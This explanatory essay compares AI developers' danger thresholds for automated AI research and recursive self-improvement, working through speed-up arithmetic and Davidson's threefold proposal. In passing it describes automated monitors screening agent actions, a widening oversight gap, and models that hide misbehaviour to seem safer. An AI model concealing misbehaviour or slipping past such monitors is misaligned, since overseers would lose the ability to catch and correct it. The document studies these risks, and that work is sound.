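# Can one danger threshold for automated AI research apply to every developer?

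## What a danger threshold for automated AI research is for

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Developers of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are working towards it, and Anthropic says automation already speeds up its own work. A danger threshold is a level of capability or acceleration, chosen in advance, at which a developer should adopt stronger safeguards or stop. For automated research, the threshold is often expressed as a multiple, such as a doubling or tripling of the pace of progress.

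### The steps of AI research

Developers improve models through a long cycle of trials, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas, such as a new training technique or an explanation for a model's misbehaviour, and choose which to test. They then design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. Next they run it, which can be as simple as starting a program or as difficult as monitoring a job across many machines for signs of failure. Finally, they analyse the results, which gives them ideas for the next round.

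AI has automated coding more than any other part of AI research. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes how the company is handing a growing share of development to Claude, its family of models. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, also argues that research has sped up by less than eight times, because coding is only part of the job. Assuming, generously, that a line of code today is as good as one from before 2025, he still calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree with him.

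Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, provides a wider measure. The company rated its research and development work on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint, in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work and operated with full autonomy in none of it. Anthropic made these ratings itself, using Slack messages and other internal records.

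The choice of ideas has changed less. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is a much narrower task than setting a research programme. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that when METR examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it found AI working largely as a research assistant with people in control. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

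### Compute, software and effective compute

Developers can make a better model by using more computing power, or compute, to train it, or by finding better algorithms, data and training methods. Software progress is the improvement that comes from the second approach, with compute held fixed.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from software progress, which puts both on one scale. For example, if a developer quadruples the compute in its training runs over a year, and its researchers improve their methods so that each unit of compute does what four units did a year before, effective compute grows 4 × 4 = 16-fold. That is four doublings, two from compute and two from software.

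Now suppose that AI doubles the pace of software progress while compute grows as before. Software supplies four doublings in the year instead of two, and compute still supplies two, so effective compute grows 64-fold, which is six doublings. Aggregate progress, the total from compute and software together, is then only one and a half times as fast as before (six doublings against four). A claim that AI has "doubled progress" is therefore unclear unless it specifies software progress or aggregate progress.

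Software progress needs compute too, because researchers have to test their ideas. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024 to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much thinking labour, while its compute kept growing at the usual rate. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and the group's guesses for the overall pace of progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the existing one. Five people from the interviewers' own contacts are weak evidence for any particular figure, but even this group, which Forethought says probably leaned towards expecting fast progress, expected 900 times the labour to make progress at most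 20 times as fast. Because progress also depends on compute, uplift, the gain in a person's or team's output from using AI, is a poor measure of the pace of AI progress.

### Why faster research counts as a danger

The worry starts from a feedback loop, which Luisa Rodriguez explains in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). If a developer can hand much of its coding and experimentation to AI, the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build its successor. OpenAI described such a loop in its 2023 safety framework and warned, in a passage that Transformer quotes in *When AI starts writing itself*, that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react." METR notes in *Forecasting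 the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate could fit into months.

The speed of AI development matters for safety because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Faster development causes problems because some things do not speed up along with the models.

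Safeguards may not keep pace with automated AI research. If models learn to help with weapons or network attacks before anyone has built defences, those attacks can cause damage even if the defences come later. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research is harder to accelerate than capabilities research because it is harder to measure. Test scores can show what a model is capable of, but a model that conceals its misbehaviour can seem safer than it is. Passing laws, retraining workers and building public understanding also take years, and faster AI progress does not speed up the legislative process.

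There is a little evidence on how much automated AI research goes to safety. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% in the part of the research that AI drove. So that week, AI-driven research at Anthropic did not favour capabilities more heavily than the rest of its research did. Shares of compute don't measure results, though, and about 88% of the compute for AI-driven research still went to work other than safety.

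Human oversight is also under strain. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a research process needs and what it gets. Automation can widen this gap by increasing the need for oversight, since agents produce more code and experiments than people can read, and by weakening the oversight people provide, since those who stop writing the code lose the close knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it. At Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck once Claude produced so much of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

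The company has automated the checking as well. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviews the records afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and sends about 50 of them to people. No employer could watch human staff so closely, and Chan and colleagues count this as an advantage of AI agents. But because people see only about 50 transcripts a week, the company relies almost entirely on the automated monitors to catch serious problems.

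Training and releasing a dangerous model currently takes the cooperation of many specialists, any of whom can refuse, resign or talk to outsiders. If AI does their work, Chan and colleagues warn, a handful of people could decide to train and release such a model with few internal or external checks. Competition adds to this concentration of power, since the developer that automates first may gain a decisive lead over the others.

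People disagree about how soon any of this could happen. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small group of nonprofits whose premises many people dispute, and even within that group most expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Anthropic writes that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

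Acceleration would also bring benefits sooner, including whatever AI can do for medicine or science. It might also bring forward tools for defence. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI forecasting that predicts when and how malicious actors might attempt an attack. AI could also speed up safety research and build better tools for oversight, much as high-level programming languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. Chan and colleagues leave open whether acceleration would be good or bad on balance. A threshold suits that uncertainty better than a ban on automation would, because it allows the early gains and adds requirements only when the pace reaches a certain level.

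### How the threshold works, and what it measures

A developer takes a measurement, compares it with the threshold, and acts if the threshold has been reached. For acceleration, the measurement is a speed-up factor, which is the pace of progress with AI help divided by a baseline pace. The baseline is either the pace in some earlier period or the developer's estimate of its current pace without AI. If a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of capabilities and now gain 20, the factor is 2. The developer would then have to act if the threshold were 2, but not if it were 3.

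How much a danger threshold protects people depends on what the developer does when it is reached. Anthropic's threshold is roughly two years of progress in one year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what the company plans to do at that point. It would record critical AI-development activity and use AI to search for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. It would pursue ambitious security research, systematically examine its models for signs that their aims differ from the intended ones, and publish its findings in risk reports open to outside review. Anthropic's policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following those alone.

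The threshold also has to come well before the danger, because safeguards take time to build. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July 2026 were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. These judgements are consistent, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

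The timing is harder to get right because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is over. Zinner notes that Anthropic has told investors it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Anthropic's policy therefore counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes.

This makes the threshold different from the more familiar kind, which concerns weapons knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can question it, or give it to people with little training and see how much further they get. The results depend mostly on the model, so they would be about the same for a copy on another company's servers.

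How much an organisation accelerates its research with a model depends on the model and on the organisation's staff, compute, software and working habits. The same model might produce quite a different speed-up at a company with a tenth of the compute for experiments. A company could even cross the threshold without a new model, by using an existing one for more of its research.

Anthropic's statements of November 2026 show the difference in practice. In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In a stock-market filing dated the next day, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true. Testing a model before release, when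 developers usually make safety decisions, therefore cannot settle whether the developer has crossed the threshold.

Outsiders also have trouble settling it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. For METR's later and much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

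Anyone who proposes one threshold for the whole industry has to answer three questions. How large a speedup should the threshold be, and a speedup of what? Does a number that suits one developer also suit another with more compute, a different history or different training methods? And can anyone, inside or outside the company, trust the measurements meant to show when a developer has reached the threshold?

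## What the published thresholds say must speed up

Several AI companies have published danger thresholds for automated research, but these thresholds measure different things. Some measure how much a researcher gets done. Others measure how fast AI capabilities grow or how soon the next model is ready. A few depend only on whether AI could do the jobs of the company's staff, not on speed.

### Four kinds of speed-up

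Researcher productivity is how much a person or team gets done in a given time. Suppose a project takes four days of a researcher's work and six days of waiting for an experiment to run. If AI lets her do her part twice as fast, the project takes eight days instead of ten. She is twice as productive while she works, but her results arrive only 1.25 times as fast. She could start a second project while she waits, if the company has spare compute for it.

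Doubling the number of experiments may not double software progress, because researchers tend to try their most promising ideas first. The researchers Forethought interviewed expected progress to speed up by far less than the increase in thinking labour.

Aggregate progress also includes compute growth, so when AI accelerates only software, aggregate progress speeds up less than software progress does.

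The time between model generations is how long a developer takes to get from one model to a clearly better one. It also measures aggregate progress, as long as the size of the improvement stays the same. A developer that makes the same improvement in half the time is progressing twice as fast. But the size of the improvement is hard to keep constant. If a company releases a model every three months instead of every six, and each release brings half the improvement, its pace hasn't changed.

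Unlike all of these, a substitution test concerns what AI could do rather than how fast anything happens. If AI could do every researcher's job but cost four times as much as their salaries, the company might well keep its staff, and progress would continue at the old pace. Conversely, AI that does nine tenths of the work very quickly could speed up research a great deal while the company still needs people for the last tenth.

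### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on how the company manages catastrophic risks. The company first published the policy in September 2023 and added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. It reasoned that AI able to advance AI development could bring rapid, unpredictable improvements, and that this ability might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

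The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI research. AI R&D-4 is a substitution test, which a model meets if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. AI R&D-5 concerns aggregate progress, and a model reaches it if it can cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute, a phrase Anthropic defines numerically.

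Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. The threshold was two years of that growth in a single year, or 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which the company rounded to about 1,000.

Anthropic built the figure of 35 from three estimates:

- Training compute grew 4.2-fold a year.
- More efficient algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold.
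- Improvements made after a model's main training run, known as post-training, were worth a further 3-fold.

The first two numbers came from published research, but Anthropic called the third an informal estimate. The threshold is quite sensitive to that estimate. If post-training contributed only a 2-fold gain a year, the baseline would fall to about 24-fold, and two years of progress in one year would be about 550-fold, less than half the original figure.

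The 2025 test also tracked the world's most capable model, whichever company had made it, so a developer well behind the leaders could have doubled its own pace without affecting the measurement. The calculation did not separate AI's contribution from that of a faster build-up of compute, although the level's general description referred to acceleration caused by AI.

AI R&D-4 was the first threshold to become hard to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged in its record of policy changes that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder (Anthropic, 2026). Ruling it out required more subjective judgement than the company liked.

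Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. The new acceleration threshold was the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." Anthropic reports that readers noticed this could mean AI had to double either the growth of capabilities or only the productivity of researchers. Anthropic settled on the growth of capabilities in version 3.1, in April 2026.

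Anthropic described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance. Still, the two readings could have led to opposite conclusions about whether the company had crossed the threshold. If Kwa is right about how much coding agents have raised researchers' output, productivity at the company had more than doubled, but aggregate progress may not have.

The wording changed again on 8 July 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts the threshold as met in either of two cases. One is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as "within a factor of 5." If those employees cost a billion dollars a year, models that could do all their work for up to five billion would meet the test. Replacing the entire research staff is far more demanding than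 replacing one entry-level researcher, but because of the generous cost allowance, Anthropic could meet this condition before replacing anyone made financial sense.

The other case is a doubling of aggregate progress. It requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research, rather than from more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

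It takes judgement to decide whether a doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation. Suppose a developer doubles its pace in a year when compute and software each grow twice as fast as before. If AI produced all of the extra software progress, it produced half of the doubling, and Anthropic would decide whether half is enough.

Using two baselines solves a different problem, which Anthropic describes in the policy's list of changes. Suppose growth in compute has supplied half of a developer's progress until now. Compute then stops growing, but AI doubles the pace of software progress. The developer's models improve as fast as before, but twice as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because a slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the acceleration from AI. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic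 recursive self-improvement, and it admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize."

This threshold also applies to fields other than AI research. It covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in any area where fast progress might threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. Anthropic tests only AI research for now, because it is easier to assess and because AI's current strengths probably lie there. The company also suggests it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

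Crossing the threshold also has different consequences than it did under the original policy. Anthropic first committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay its models only in certain circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model past the threshold, it will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors at this level have strong safety measures, it will also match them. Otherwise it may pause but has not promised to. Meeting the threshold, as Anthropic announced it had in November 2026, therefore did not by itself oblige the company to stop.

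### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. This is an unusual measure of researcher productivity because it describes the help researchers get rather than how much more they produce. The same assistant would help a researcher who programs all day more than one who spends the day waiting for results.

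OpenAI requires stronger security at the High level and expects to have made significant progress on safety research by then. It treats the level as an early milestone, a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate." It doesn't require evidence that models are improving faster.

The Critical level has two alternative tests. One is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI treats as a leading indicator, meaning it should appear before progress accelerates. Like a substitution test, it concerns ability, but the agent must be better than human researchers, not just able to replace them. The framework sets no limit on the agent's cost, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include cost in their substitution tests.

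The other test measures the time between model generations. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, because it can only confirm an acceleration that has already happened. A model meets it by causing a "generational model improvement" in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace has to last for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks, which implies a normal interval of about 20 weeks.

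*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (*OpenAI's red line* for short) argues that this test is too permissive. It also argues that nobody can measure the test, because OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare improvements across releases or specify how many months "several" is. The pair of models in OpenAI's example gives some idea of the size of a generation, but agreeing on an equivalent step becomes harder as models change. For example, a gain on mathematics problems can't easily be compared with a gain in working for hours without supervision.

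The complaint that the test is too permissive also has some merit. If "several months" means three, and each generation takes four weeks, the developer would have gone through about three generations before it could confirm that it had met the test. The superhuman researcher test is meant to give a warning before then, but it might not if AI can speed up research fivefold while still being worse than the best human researchers at some parts of the job.

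OpenAI attaches a heavier consequence to its Critical level than Anthropic does to its doubling. It would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, though the halt could be short if suitable safeguards were ready. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold has the same rule, and in September 2026 the company concluded that its model Astra had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards the company adopted to release the model.

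These levels may not last much longer. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document written largely in 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It was still applying the existing framework to Astra on 1 September. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations in California and the European Union and partly overlaps with the voluntary framework.

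### Google DeepMind and other companies

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development enough that AI progress is substantially faster than its historical rate. This most naturally refers to aggregate progress. The framework gives no number for "substantially."

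A model reaches Google DeepMind's automation level if it could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. This cost limit is stricter than Anthropic's, which allows up to five times the cost. Google DeepMind's level may require automating less work than Anthropic's, depending on whether "any team" means a single team or every team.

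Other companies have put less emphasis on the speed of research. Amazon's 2025 framework has a critical level for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models, so it also concerns substitution rather than speed. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither had a threshold for faster AI research.

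| Developer and date | Level | What it counts | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI R&D-4 | Substitution | An entry-level remote researcher |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI R&D-5 | Aggregate progress | Twice the 2018–2024 average |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated R&D | Substitution, or aggregate progress | All research staff at up to five times the cost, or twice the baseline pace |
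| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Researcher productivity | A mid-career engineer's help for every researcher |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Superhuman ability, or time between generations | Better than human research scientists, or one fifth of the 2024 time |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration | Aggregate progress | "Substantially" faster |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automation | Substitution | Any team, at comparable cost |

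None of these thresholds is based on software progress alone, even though software is what AI researchers directly improve. The companies also don't share a reference point. The substitution tests refer to each company's own employees, so the same model could meet the test at a company whose research is routine and fail it at one whose research is unusually difficult.

Newer proposals from the same companies place more emphasis on industry-wide rules. In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each successive capability level. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they would measure those levels partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Such a threshold depends on a model's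 capability, regardless of how quickly the developer reached it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation that would include limits on recursive self-improvement.

### Putting the speed-ups on one scale

The thresholds for software progress, aggregate progress and the time between generations can be compared by how much effective compute a developer would gain in a year. The calculations below are illustrative, not any company's official conversion. They start from an example in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, in which a developer's compute grows threefold a year and its software also improves threefold, so its effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold.

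This developer normally makes two threefold steps of progress a year, one from compute and one from software, which multiply to ninefold growth. To double its aggregate progress, it has to take four such steps in a year, which multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. This is why Anthropic equates a doubling with roughly 81-fold growth, rather than the 18-fold growth that comes from doubling nine.

Suppose instead that AI triples software progress and leaves compute growth unchanged. Software then supplies three steps, or 27-fold growth, and compute still supplies one. The total is again four steps, or 27 × 3 = 81-fold growth. For this developer, tripled software progress is therefore the same threshold as doubled aggregate progress.

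Tripling aggregate progress takes six steps, or 729-fold growth in effective compute. If compute still supplies only one of those steps, software must supply the other five, so software progress must run at five times its normal pace.

OpenAI's threshold, a generation of progress in one fifth of the usual time, can be put on the same scale if a generation is a fixed amount of aggregate progress. Five times the normal pace is ten steps a year, and software would have to supply nine of them. Progress would grow 59,049-fold if that pace lasted a whole year, but OpenAI requires it to last only several months. Over three months, the growth would be about 16-fold, a little more than this developer normally gains in a year.

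| Speed-up for this developer | Software progress | Aggregate progress | Growth in effective compute over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 9-fold |
| Software doubled | 2× | 1.5× | 27-fold |
| Software tripled, or aggregate doubled | 3× | 2× | 81-fold |
| Aggregate tripled | 5× | 3× | 729-fold |
| Same generational gain in one fifth of the time | 9× | 5× | 59,049-fold |

The table has no row for researcher productivity because it doesn't turn into software progress at a fixed rate. OpenAI's High level could correspond to a small speed-up or a large one, depending on how much the company's researchers could do with an extra engineer and how much compute they had for additional experiments. Substitution tests can't go in the table either, because they specify what AI can do but not the resulting pace of progress.

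### Why the match depends on compute

Tripled software and doubled aggregate progress match only because compute and software contributed equally in the example. For other developers, the relation follows from a short formula. Let *c* be the share of a developer's normal progress that comes from compute, counted in steps as above, and let *S* be the speed-up in software progress. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, then

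aggregate speed-up = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *S*.

Only the software part speeds up, while the compute part continues at the same rate. With *c* = 0.5 and *S* = 3, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, as in the example.

Another developer's effective compute might also grow 9-fold a year, but with two thirds of the progress coming from compute. Its compute would grow about 4.3-fold a year and its software would improve about 2.1-fold. Tripling the rate of software progress would make aggregate progress only 2/3 + 1/3 × 3 = 1.67 times as fast. Effective compute would then grow about 39-fold a year, less than half the 81-fold growth that a doubling requires. To double aggregate progress, this developer would have to make software progress four times as fast.

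At the other extreme, a developer whose compute has not been growing gets all of its progress from software, so tripling software progress also triples its aggregate progress. A policy based on tripled software progress would treat this developer the same as the one that relies mostly on compute, but under a policy based on doubled aggregate progress, only the developer with flat compute would have crossed the threshold.

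| Share of normal progress from compute | Aggregate speed-up if software progress triples | Software speed-up needed to double aggregate progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 2× |
| 40% | 2.2× | 2.7× |
| One half | 2× | 3× |
| Two thirds | 1.67× | 4× |

The row for 40% corresponds to the estimates behind Anthropic's 2025 threshold. Compute growth of 4.2-fold a year accounts for about two fifths of the 35-fold total on this scale, and algorithms and post-training account for the rest. If those estimates were right, tripling the speed of software progress would have more than doubled aggregate progress, and a software speed-up of about 2.7-fold would have been enough to reach the threshold.

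A higher multiple doesn't always mean a larger gain, either. If the developer with flat compute normally improves its software threefold a year, tripling its pace gives it 27-fold growth. The developer in Anthropic's example gets 81-fold growth by doubling its pace. Someone worried about how quickly dangerous capabilities arrive might care more about the 81-fold growth, while someone looking for signs of a feedback loop would care more about the tripling.

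Even the same doubling can mean very different amounts of progress. Growth of 81-fold in a year is a doubling for a developer that normally grows 9-fold a year, but it is only about 1.2 times as fast as the 35-fold baseline that Anthropic used in 2025. So the choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice between a doubling and a tripling.

The formula assumes that compute keeps growing at its earlier rate, but a developer may run short of chips or money. Suppose the developer in Anthropic's example has tripled its software progress, but its compute stops growing for a year. It gains 27-fold from software and nothing from compute, which is three threefold steps instead of the usual two. Its aggregate progress is therefore 1.5 times the old pace, which is less than double. If compute grows threefold again the next year, the same software progress gives a total gain of 81-fold for that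 year. The developer would then reach the doubling because new data centres had opened, even though its AI was contributing the same amount to research as the year before.

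## The argument for drawing the line at threefold

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposes that a developer should treat AI as very dangerous if it could make the developer's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. He argues for this threshold in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a short Forethought note that he presents as rough work.

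Davidson focuses on software because it can improve without new chips. Developers can roughly estimate one another's stock of compute, and all of them have to wait for new chips and investors' money, which restrains competition. Outsiders can't see how fast a company's algorithms are improving. Davidson fears that if software alone could bring very rapid progress, developers would rush to avoid falling behind.

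### The premises and the warning signs

Davidson's argument has four steps:

1. AI that triples software progress would probably have to be able to automate more than 75% of AI research tasks.
2. A developer that used to halve the compute it needs to train a given model every 12 months would now halve it every 4 months. Three halvings make each unit of compute go eight times as far after a year. Davidson compares this to going from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year with no extra training compute.
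3. Soon after software progress triples, it may become much faster still.
4. The developer therefore needs a warning before the pace triples, and Davidson sets it at a doubling.

The eightfold gain depends on how fast the developer was improving before. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk from September 2023, used an estimate that training algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Making three years of progress at that rate in one year would give a gain of about 16-fold. Neither figure includes gains from better prompting, fine-tuning or tools for the model to use, which Davidson also expects to speed up.

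Davidson suggests watching for either of two warning signs, both of which he had proposed in the talk. One is that the developer makes three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause. For a developer that used to halve its training compute every year, this means an eightfold reduction within 18 months. He asks for three years' worth so that a lucky streak doesn't count as a warning sign, and he wants developers to measure their progress every two months. If AI is very likely the cause, a year's progress in six months would be enough. If the cause is unclear, he would still want the developer to pause while it investigates.

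The other sign is that AI can carry out many AI research tasks on its own. A developer might choose ten tasks and argue that a model that can't do at least five couldn't speed up research much. The test has to be easy enough that any model able to triple software progress would almost certainly pass, but it doesn't have to measure the speed-up. If a model passes but the developer doubts that it would speed up research, the developer could run a randomised trial of its effect on a few employees' work.

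Either sign would call for a pause unless the developer had protective measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model.

### Threefold progress without near-full automation

The link between a threefold pace and 75% automation matters because it makes a measurement of speed evidence of what AI can do. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose researchers do their tasks one after another, and AI takes over three quarters of the work and finishes it in a ninth of the time people needed. The AI's part then takes 1/12 of the original total and the people's part still takes 1/4, which add up to 1/3, so the pace triples.

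But this assumes that AI either takes over a task completely or doesn't help with it at all. If AI instead helps people do every task three times as fast, the pace also triples, and people still direct all of the work. METR similarly objected that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Anthropic's experience supports the objection. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly by using AI as an assistant. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the change. If Anthropic's earlier progress came equally from compute and software, the pace of its software progress had roughly tripled. Anthropic may therefore have come close to Davidson's danger line while people still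 ran its research, although the estimate is very uncertain and AI probably didn't cause all of the acceleration.

Davidson could reply that hours of work matter more than whole tasks. If AI does three quarters of the labour within each task, it has automated 75% of the work, even though a person directs every task. This reply supports the percentage but weakens the conclusion he draws from it, because such an AI might be unable to choose a research direction or recognise a misleading result. It would therefore be less worrying than a system that could run most of the research alone.

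AI could also automate most research tasks without tripling the pace of progress, because experiments take time to run. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if AI let staff work four times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. For a developer that normally gets half of its progress from compute, this means software progress would be 2.5 times as fast as usual. Davidson's earlier model of AI development allowed for this. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that research inputs in Davidson's model depended on compute as well as on the share of tasks that AI had automated.

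Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Davidson requires AI to be a plausible cause of the speedup in order to exclude cases like this. But developers were already using AI to write code when reasoning models appeared, so they would have had trouble ruling out AI as a cause.

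### From threefold to faster still

Davidson expects progress to accelerate further, but this depends on whether AI improves itself faster than new improvements become hard to find. In his talk he imagines an AI researcher that writes three papers in three months, and the findings let its developer run two copies on the same hardware. The easiest discoveries come first, so the next doubling takes four papers. Two copies can write those in two months, so progress speeds up. If the next doubling took eight papers, the two copies would need four months, and progress would slow down.

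Progress therefore accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Davidson cites Epoch AI's work on image recognition, where each doubling in efficiency seemed to take slightly less than twice the effort of the last. He warns that the data are noisy and may not apply to other kinds of AI. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines evidence from several areas of computing and concludes that the feedback is probably strong enough for progress to keep accelerating.

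However, both the example and the paper assume that AI does all of the research. If AI does three quarters of it, as in the calculation above, doubling the AI's speed again raises the overall pace only from 3 to about 3.4, because the people's share now takes most of the time. The pace could not exceed 4, however fast the AI became, unless AI took over the remaining quarter too. Davidson's best answer is that it might soon do so, since a year at the threefold pace would bring much better models.

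Davidson considers the need for large experiments the strongest objection, though not a decisive one. He suggests that plentiful AI labour could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop the experiment once the answer is clear, and learn more from small trials. Some improvements, such as better prompts, need no large experiments. Long training runs may not be a firm limit either. If researchers had made training 10,000 times as efficient, a developer could train for one month instead of three and still keep a 3,333-fold gain.

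These workarounds are plausible, but nobody has tried them with such large amounts of AI labour. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* projects significant further acceleration after full automation, though less than the most extreme predictions, and calls its analysis speculative. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop.

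### Pace, level and safeguards

A fast pace isn't necessarily dangerous. A developer far behind the leaders could triple its pace and produce only models no better than those other companies had released a year earlier. But a developer progressing at its usual pace might be one model away from AI that could help plan a devastating attack.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's warning that acceleration could result in the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models."

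Davidson's argument also depends on the level AI has reached. He points out that making a 2023 model ten times cheaper to run would only have allowed more copies of a fairly limited system. For AI that could do all of a researcher's mental work, the same gain would be like expanding a workforce from 30 million to 300 million. He expects progress to accelerate just as extremely dangerous capabilities emerge and existing methods of controlling models begin to fail.

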